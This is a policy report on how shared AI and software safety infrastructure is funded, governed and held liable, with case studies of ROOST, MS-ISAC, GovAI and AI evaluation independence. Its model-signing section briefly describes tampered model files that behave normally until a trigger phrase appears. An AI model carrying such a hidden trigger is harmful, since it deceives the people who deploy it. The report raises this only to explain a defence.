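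PHP's finances resemble OpenSSL's in 2014. According to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*, the project has one full-time employee, alongside contractors and volunteers. Most companies that depend on PHP pay nothing toward it. In November, OpenSSF's *The PHP Security Wake-Up Call* (2026) called for sustained investment and proposed five steps for policymakers.

### Signing AI models

OpenSSF has begun to apply the same methods to AI. Organizations often download models that others have trained, and someone could replace a model's files with altered ones that behave normally until a particular phrase appears. In 2025, OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing software, which makes a fingerprint of every file in a model and signs a list of the fingerprints. Before loading the model, a user's computer recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the signed list. NVIDIA's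 model catalogue and Kaggle, a site where people share data and models, have adopted this kind of signing.

A valid signature on a sepsis model would show a rural hospital that it had received the developer's files intact, but not whether the model works on its patients. The main difference between repairing software and testing clinical AI is that a model's performance depends on where it is used. Once a maintainer corrects how PHP handles memory, the correction works for everyone who installs it, but an identical copy of a sepsis model can do well at one hospital and badly at another, as Epic's did.

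An organization that uses a library usually only has to install updates, but some updates also require testing. The PHP fix took so long partly because it might have broken outside developers' add-ons, and a site with such an add-on needs to do some testing before it updates.

### ROOST's tools for small online platforms

Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a nonprofit that gives small online platforms free software for finding and removing harmful content. It launched in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years, from philanthropies and companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox.

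Osprey is a rules engine that applies a platform's rules to activity as it happens. A rule might flag any new account that sends the same link to 50 people in an hour. Bluesky, Discord and Matrix use Osprey. Coop is a review console where moderators see flagged posts, decide what to do and report illegal material to the authorities. ROOST bought the technology behind Coop from a startup, Cove, in July 2025, according to ROOST's *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026). Cove had run the software for its customers, so ROOST spent months rebuilding it so that users could run it themselves. Coop 1.0 came out in June 2026.

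To find child sexual abuse images, Coop compares the fingerprints of uploaded pictures with those of known illegal ones. It also connects to AI classifiers that look for new images. In November 2026, OpenAI added a free classifier for organizations that can review and report flagged images, which Coop lets them do (ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026)). A small platform without a review system could not have qualified for the classifier on its own.

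The best-documented small user is Kyodo, a messaging platform whose users have sent more than 700 million messages in two years. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026) reports that Coop costs Kyodo $260 a month, 60% less than the alternatives, and took a few days to set up. In two weeks it caught 19 threats to child safety that Kyodo would otherwise have missed. This is the supplier's own account, and it doesn't report how many false alarms Coop raised or how many cases it missed.

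It is harder to tell how many others use Coop. By mid-September 2026, ROOST (2026) had recorded 2,057 unique cloners (users or machines that copied the code) but only 942 unique visitors to the project's page, so automated systems probably made many of the copies.

ROOST also shares open AI models that classify text, and these need the same local testing as clinical AI. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) advise platforms to choose a model by its accuracy on their own policies, its cost and its speed. They recall that in 1996 a profanity filter stopped residents of Scunthorpe, England, from signing up for AOL because the town's name contains a four-letter profanity.

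Kyodo has averaged almost a million messages a day, so even a classifier that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand would send moderators about 960 harmless messages daily. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take one person eight hours. ROOST can supply the model and the console for free, but Kyodo has to decide how many false alarms its staff can handle and set the classifier's threshold to match.

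## Who pays, who decides and who is liable

Kyodo can run Coop cheaply because philanthropies and technology companies pay for ROOST's work. Funders of a shared service can withdraw their money, and they can influence what the service does and whom it serves.

| Source of money | Examples | Who can withdraw it | Whose interest it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member fees | Assess-AI, Health-ISAC | Each member, at renewal | Organizations that can afford the fee |
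| Vendor fees | BeeKeeperAI, the American Heart Association's laboratory | Each vendor, for example after a poor result | Vendors that expect a good result |
| Grants from large companies | Alpha-Omega, part of ROOST's budget | A few donors, when their pledges end | Users of the software that the donors depend on |
| Philanthropy | Duke's Practice Network | The foundation, usually when a grant ends | New projects more than the upkeep of old ones |
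| Government | AI Airlock, TEF-Health | A legislature or agency, in one decision | Groups that are a current political priority, including some that could never pay |

Fees that rise with size can still take a larger share of revenue from small members. Health-ISAC charges $2,400 a year to organizations with revenue below $100 million and $30,000 to those with $10 billion to $15 billion. A hospital with revenue of $20 million pays about 50 times as large a share of its revenue as a company with $12 billion.

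### How the Multi-State center lost its federal money

The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which warns state and local governments about cyberattacks, has had to replace federal funding with member fees. It had received federal funding since 2005 and charged members nothing. According to the National Association of Counties' *Cybersecurity group retools after funding cut* (2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) cut $10 million, about half of the center's budget, in March 2025. The remaining federal funding ended on September 30, when CISA's agreement with the Center for Internet Security (CIS), the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, expired. CISA (2025) described this as the agreement's planned end and said it would support governments directly with grants, free tools and expertise.

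CIS kept the services going at a cost of about $1 million a month and introduced fees in June 2025. According to CIS's *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*, an organization with an annual budget under $25 million pays up to $1,495, and one with a budget of more than $1 billion pays $29,995. A state can instead buy membership for all its local governments, for $175,000 if it has fewer than a million people and $850,000 if it has 15 to 25 million.

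MS-ISAC had 18,574 members when the federal money ended. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, about 70% fewer, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). About half of the 5,618 were local bodies enrolled through their states. CIS has also cited a figure of almost 28,000, which includes every organization entitled to join through a paid statewide membership, whether or not it has joined.

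In June, 1,592 members had budgets under $25 million, and 254 of these received a free or discounted membership. It is unclear how many of the original members were that small, so the share of small members that left is unknown. The hardship waiver makes membership free for organizations of this size that cannot afford the fee, but it lasts only a year.

State governments made the membership decision for many towns. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and its departure affected nearly 500 local bodies. Kentucky decided that membership was not worth the cost. In its *Cyber Communication 2025* (2025), Tennessee's state government offered to pay for one year of membership for every local government. Texas bought a statewide membership, and GovTech reports that more than 1,500 public bodies there already belonged. A town of 6,000 people could therefore keep or lose its protection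 without any change in its own budget or needs.

The old budget of about $20 million came to roughly $1,100 per member. Spread over 5,618 members, it would be about $3,600 each, more than twice what the smallest towns pay. CIS has closed part of this gap with its own money, staff cuts and automation. New members now get a self-guided tour instead of a welcome session with a person. CIS says the quality of its warnings has held up. Although the center lost most of its members, the data it gets from members' security sensors has declined only slightly, probably because many of those that left had supplied little.

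MS-ISAC also had to decide what to give organizations that do not pay. According to CIS's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* (2025), they get public versions of threat reports about two weeks after members do, and security advisories typically within 72 hours. The delay gives governments a reason to pay, but attackers can move faster. Attempts to exploit PHP2Shell, for example, began before the patch came out. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) reported in February on a more generous plan, MS-ISAC Connect, which would give nonmembers free access to events, peers and the center's data. Fewer members will pay if the plan gives away everything they value.

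Federal money has partly returned through grants. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs a cybersecurity grant program for state and local governments, at first barred recipients from spending the money on MS-ISAC services. CIS's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding* (2026) reports that recipients have been able to buy individual CIS services since June 16, 2026. SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026) reports that FEMA still ruled out membership fees that bundle services, because it could not judge whether the price was reasonable. An undated CIS announcement, *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, says the grants can now pay for membership as well. The grant program's future is uncertain. StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) describes officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee urging Congress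 in November to reauthorize it. ITIF's *Congress Can Strengthen State and Local Cybersecurity in One Bill* (2026) covers a Senate bill from June that would fund MS-ISAC directly.

Fees have given members more say. Kizzee (2026), in *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community*, reports that the center has set up an interim governance board to give them a stronger voice in its decisions. Governments that could not pay are no longer members, so the board may hear less from the towns with the least money.

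### GovAI leaves city hall

The GovAI Coalition, which publishes the AI FactSheet, is changing its funding before it is forced to. On April 14, 2026, San José's city council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. The Packard Foundation gave $150,000 for the transition, and Macasero reports that federal nonprofit status was expected to take about nine months, or until early 2027. Khaled Tawfik, San José's chief information officer and chair of the coalition's board, told Andrews (2026), in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*, that the change would make the coalition sustainable and open it to philanthropic funding.

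The coalition's dependence on San José had become a risk. The city faced a $56 million deficit and had restricted hiring, and cutting the coalition's staff would have affected more than 900 agencies elsewhere. Under the new structure, San José shares responsibility with at least six other board members. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their cities, and no city has a reserved seat. This keeps any one government from controlling the coalition, but also leaves small towns without a guaranteed voice. Most of the board members named in April were chief information officers, a post that a town of 6,000 people seldom has.

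The grant would pay for about 1,500 hours of work at $100 an hour, less than one full-time employee works in a year. After that, the coalition plans to rely on grants, paid events, training and private sponsors. Sponsorship by AI vendors could create a conflict of interest because the coalition reviews their FactSheets. San José's purchasing rules kept vendors out of some activities, and the nonprofit will need its own rule.

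A membership fee would avoid that conflict. At $500 a year, 900 agencies would bring in $450,000. If 70% left, as happened at MS-ISAC, that would fall to $135,000, less than the Packard grant. More might leave, since anyone can copy the coalition's templates for free.

### Control over a test and control over its resources

A tester depends on more than money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) proposes the PAAI framework, named after its four dimensions of Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence.

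- Power has two parts. Design authority means deciding what to test, what counts as harm and how to score the results. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing, data, money and access to models that the test needs.
- Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use those resources, including how long they last and who can end them.
- Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous enough and fits the place where people will use the system.
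- Independence is whether the evaluator can choose what to test, publish the results and keep testing without anyone's approval.

They also distinguish between setting a test's rules and contributing questions or data under someone else's rules. A partner that only contributes can do much of the work and still have little control.

The team applied the framework to twelve projects that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions between late 2022 and 2025.

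| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls its resources | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, or shared | Others | 4 | Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound |
| Dependent innovation | The African evaluator | Others, or no resources used | 5 | AfroBench, a test in 64 African languages |
| Constrained independence | The African evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | 3 | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study in Uganda |

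In the Barcelona study, hospitals in five African countries collected scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Spain designed and analyzed the test. The work ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so a lack of computing power did not keep the African hospitals out of the analysis. AfroBench's African designers depended on temporary computing credits from Google and OpenAI. Only two projects were highly independent: Sunbird AI's, which a foundation grant paid for, and a South African study of sentiment in tweets. The South African team had no dedicated funding and used university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. Control does not have to be expensive, though relying on volunteers limited the study's scale.

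Evaluators who designed a test but did not control its resources never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also treat a foundation grant as the evaluator's own resource, since the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the grant period. Government money can be less secure, as when CISA cut half of its funding for MS-ISAC six months before their agreement expired.

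### Kenya's role in the joint exercises

Adan and colleagues also looked at richer countries. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models, ran three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Adan and colleagues coded the role of each of the ten member institutes. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led in all three.

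Kenya took on a larger part in the design without gaining more control of resources. In February 2025, its institute marked the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Apart from the leads, only France's institute also contributed new tasks. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. The reports do not record Kenya or Canada running a model in either exercise, so national income alone does not explain which countries ran models.

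The division of work may have affected quality. In the July exercise, AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of answers, depending on the judge. In most categories, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice bad scores in Kiswahili but did not control the judges. The records do not show that this arrangement caused the errors.

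The study relies on public documents, so it may miss roles that the reports leave out. It also cannot distinguish an institute that chose not to run models from one that could not. The twelve projects are the ones with enough documentation to study, not a representative sample. They include Kenya's part in two of the joint exercises. Three researchers coded each case and settled disagreements by discussion, but did not report how often they disagreed. The team plans interviews to learn how the institutes agreed on their roles.

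### The same questions for a rural clinic

This example extrapolates from the framework of Adan and colleagues, who did not study clinics. Suppose a rural clinic belongs to a network led by a large hospital. The hospital chooses an AI note-taker, designs the test and scores the notes on its own computers. The clinic supplies ten notes a month and a nurse who compares them with recordings of the visits.

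| Dimension | The clinic's position | A change that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Design authority | The nurse marks errors by the hospital's rules | The clinic chooses one measure, such as errors in visits with an interpreter |
| Infrastructure authority | The hospital holds the software, scores and budget | The clinic keeps its own scores and a copy of the analysis code |
| Access | The hospital can drop the clinic at any time | A written agreement for several years, with notice |
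| Adequacy | The average mostly reflects patients in the city | A separate result for the rural clinics |
| Independence | The clinic needs permission to warn others | The right to share its results and switch the tool off |

Like Kenya in February 2025, the clinic supplies labor and local knowledge for a test that someone else controls. The comparison is limited because an AI safety institute exists to evaluate AI, while a clinic mainly needs a note-taker that works. If the clinic took control of everything, it would need its own analyst and software, and would lose the savings that made it join.

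The clinic should probably ask first for the right to see its own results and to switch the tool off, and then for the right to choose a measure. The first two rights protect patients directly and place little burden on the hospital. The third matters because the clinic may know about a problem that the hospital rarely sees. Several clinics could also hire an analyst together, which would give them some control of the resources without each paying a full salary.

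### When vendors pay the tester or help to run it

A vendor that pays for a test has a reason to choose a lenient laboratory. Medical research offers the best evidence on how much a sponsor's money affects results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review of studies of drugs and medical devices, found that those sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favorable results and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. Some of the difference may arise because companies sponsor trials of products they already expect to do well.

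Kim and colleagues chose outside assessors for their assurance method to reduce conflicts of interest, but they note that outsiders may lack access to important data. *Consumer Reports* avoids such conflicts by buying the products it tests and taking no advertising. Staying independent is harder for a laboratory that tests sepsis alerts, because it needs the vendor's cooperation to run them.

Disclosure is the most common safeguard. Vendors largely fund the group purchasing organizations that negotiate prices for hospitals, and US law makes it a crime to pay someone to recommend products that Medicare and similar programs pay for. Federal rules exempt vendors' payments to these organizations if they are disclosed. The contract with each hospital must state that the fee is 3% or less, or give the amount, and the hospital must receive a written account of these payments each year.

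Disclosure of conflicts of interest has a poor record. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not correct for it enough.

Changing who hires and pays the tester has worked better. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment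 changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. The Nordic proposal for primary care resembles this design, but nobody has tried the proposal.

Vendors can also influence a tester through its governance, which was part of the dispute over CHAI. A tester can limit vendors to a minority of board seats and exclude them from decisions about individual products, but there is little evidence on how much such limits help. Dependence on one company can also develop when that company has no board seat. In September 2026, CIS began an AI cyber defense pilot with OpenAI for state and local governments, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). If governments come to rely on the tools, they will need OpenAI to keep supplying them.

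### Who answers to a patient when a shared test was wrong

Suppose a laboratory's report overstates how many sepsis cases an alert catches. A rural hospital relies on the report, the alert misses a case, and the patient dies. In the United States, state law mostly governs the family's claims, and the details vary.

The clinicians and the hospital are the most likely defendants. A court would ask whether the clinicians gave the care that reasonably careful colleagues would have given, and the lack of an alert would not excuse them for missing obvious signs of sepsis. The hospital is liable for its employees' negligence and, in many states, for its own carelessness in choosing and maintaining equipment. The laboratory's report would help the hospital show that it took reasonable care, but less so if staff knew that the test patients were very different from theirs. Patients of most federally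 qualified health centers have to bring such claims against the federal government, because federal law treats the centers' staff as federal employees for this purpose.

The family could also sue the vendor. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, which affects whether the family must prove carelessness or only a defect. A new EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and it covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

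The laboratory has no contract with the patient, but it may still be liable. Many states let an injured person sue someone who carelessly performed a safety service for another party, if the harm happened because that party relied on the service. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a shopper sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. Courts have not settled how these rules apply to an AI laboratory.

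Contracts determine how the hospital, vendor and laboratory divide the loss. If the laboratory's contract limits its liability to the price of the test, the limit generally binds the hospital but not the patient. The hospital could owe the family a large sum and recover only a few thousand dollars. Shared testing also concentrates the risk. If 30 hospitals rely on the same wrong report and each faces a $1 million claim, a laboratory with $5 million of insurance could cover only a sixth of the total. A small hospital should ask how much insurance the laboratory has and how many hospitals rely on it.

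### What privacy law requires for pooled records

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers identifiable records held by health providers, insurers and their contractors. It normally doesn't cover totals such as "420 of 600 cases caught". Records of individual patients can leave a hospital for testing or monitoring in several ways.

| Route | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| De-identified data | Removing 18 kinds of identifier, including exact dates, or having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small |
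| Limited data set | Removing names, record numbers and other direct identifiers, and signing an agreement on how the recipient may use the data. Dates, towns and ZIP codes can stay, but the use must be research, public health or health care operations |
| Contractor working for the hospital | A contract that restricts use and requires safeguards. The contractor should receive only the data it needs |
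| Research on identifiable records | Each patient's permission, or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board |

ACR's Assess-AI registry requires the date of each scan, so a hospital cannot rely on removing the 18 identifiers and needs another route, such as a limited data set with a signed agreement. A contractor may combine several hospitals' records to compare performance on the hospitals' behalf, but holding identifiable records does not in itself entitle it to use them to build its own product.

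Federal rules for many addiction treatment records are stricter than HIPAA, as are some state laws. HIPAA usually does not cover a town's chatbot logs, but state privacy and open-records laws may, so towns should remove personal details from residents' questions before sharing the questions with one another.

### Joint purchasing and information exchange among hospitals

Hospitals compete with one another, so antitrust law limits what they can agree on. Federal guidance from 1996 described arrangements that the government would not normally challenge. Hospitals could buy a product together if their combined purchases were less than 35% of its sales in the market and its cost equaled less than 20% of each hospital's revenue. They could exchange figures on prices and wages if an outside party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined data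 from at least five hospitals, with none given more than 25% of the weight.

The Justice Department withdrew this guidance in February 2023, and the Federal Trade Commission did so that July. In December 2024, both also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These decisions did not make joint purchasing or data sharing illegal, and courts still weigh the harm to competition against the benefits in most such cases. But hospitals can no longer treat the old thresholds as protection. A network should check for newer guidance before relying on any.

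Sharing an alert's error rates carries little antitrust risk, because they are not prices or wages. Hospitals should be more careful about exchanging what each pays for an AI note-taker or for the nurses who check its drafts. An agreement that no hospital in a region will buy an untested product is riskier still, since a vendor could call it a boycott. The network would be safer publishing its test results and letting each hospital decide for itself. Small rural hospitals that are far apart may hardly compete, which lowers the risk. Towns have more protection when they make joint demands of a vendor, because a 1984 federal law bars antitrust damages against local governments, though a court can still order them to stop.
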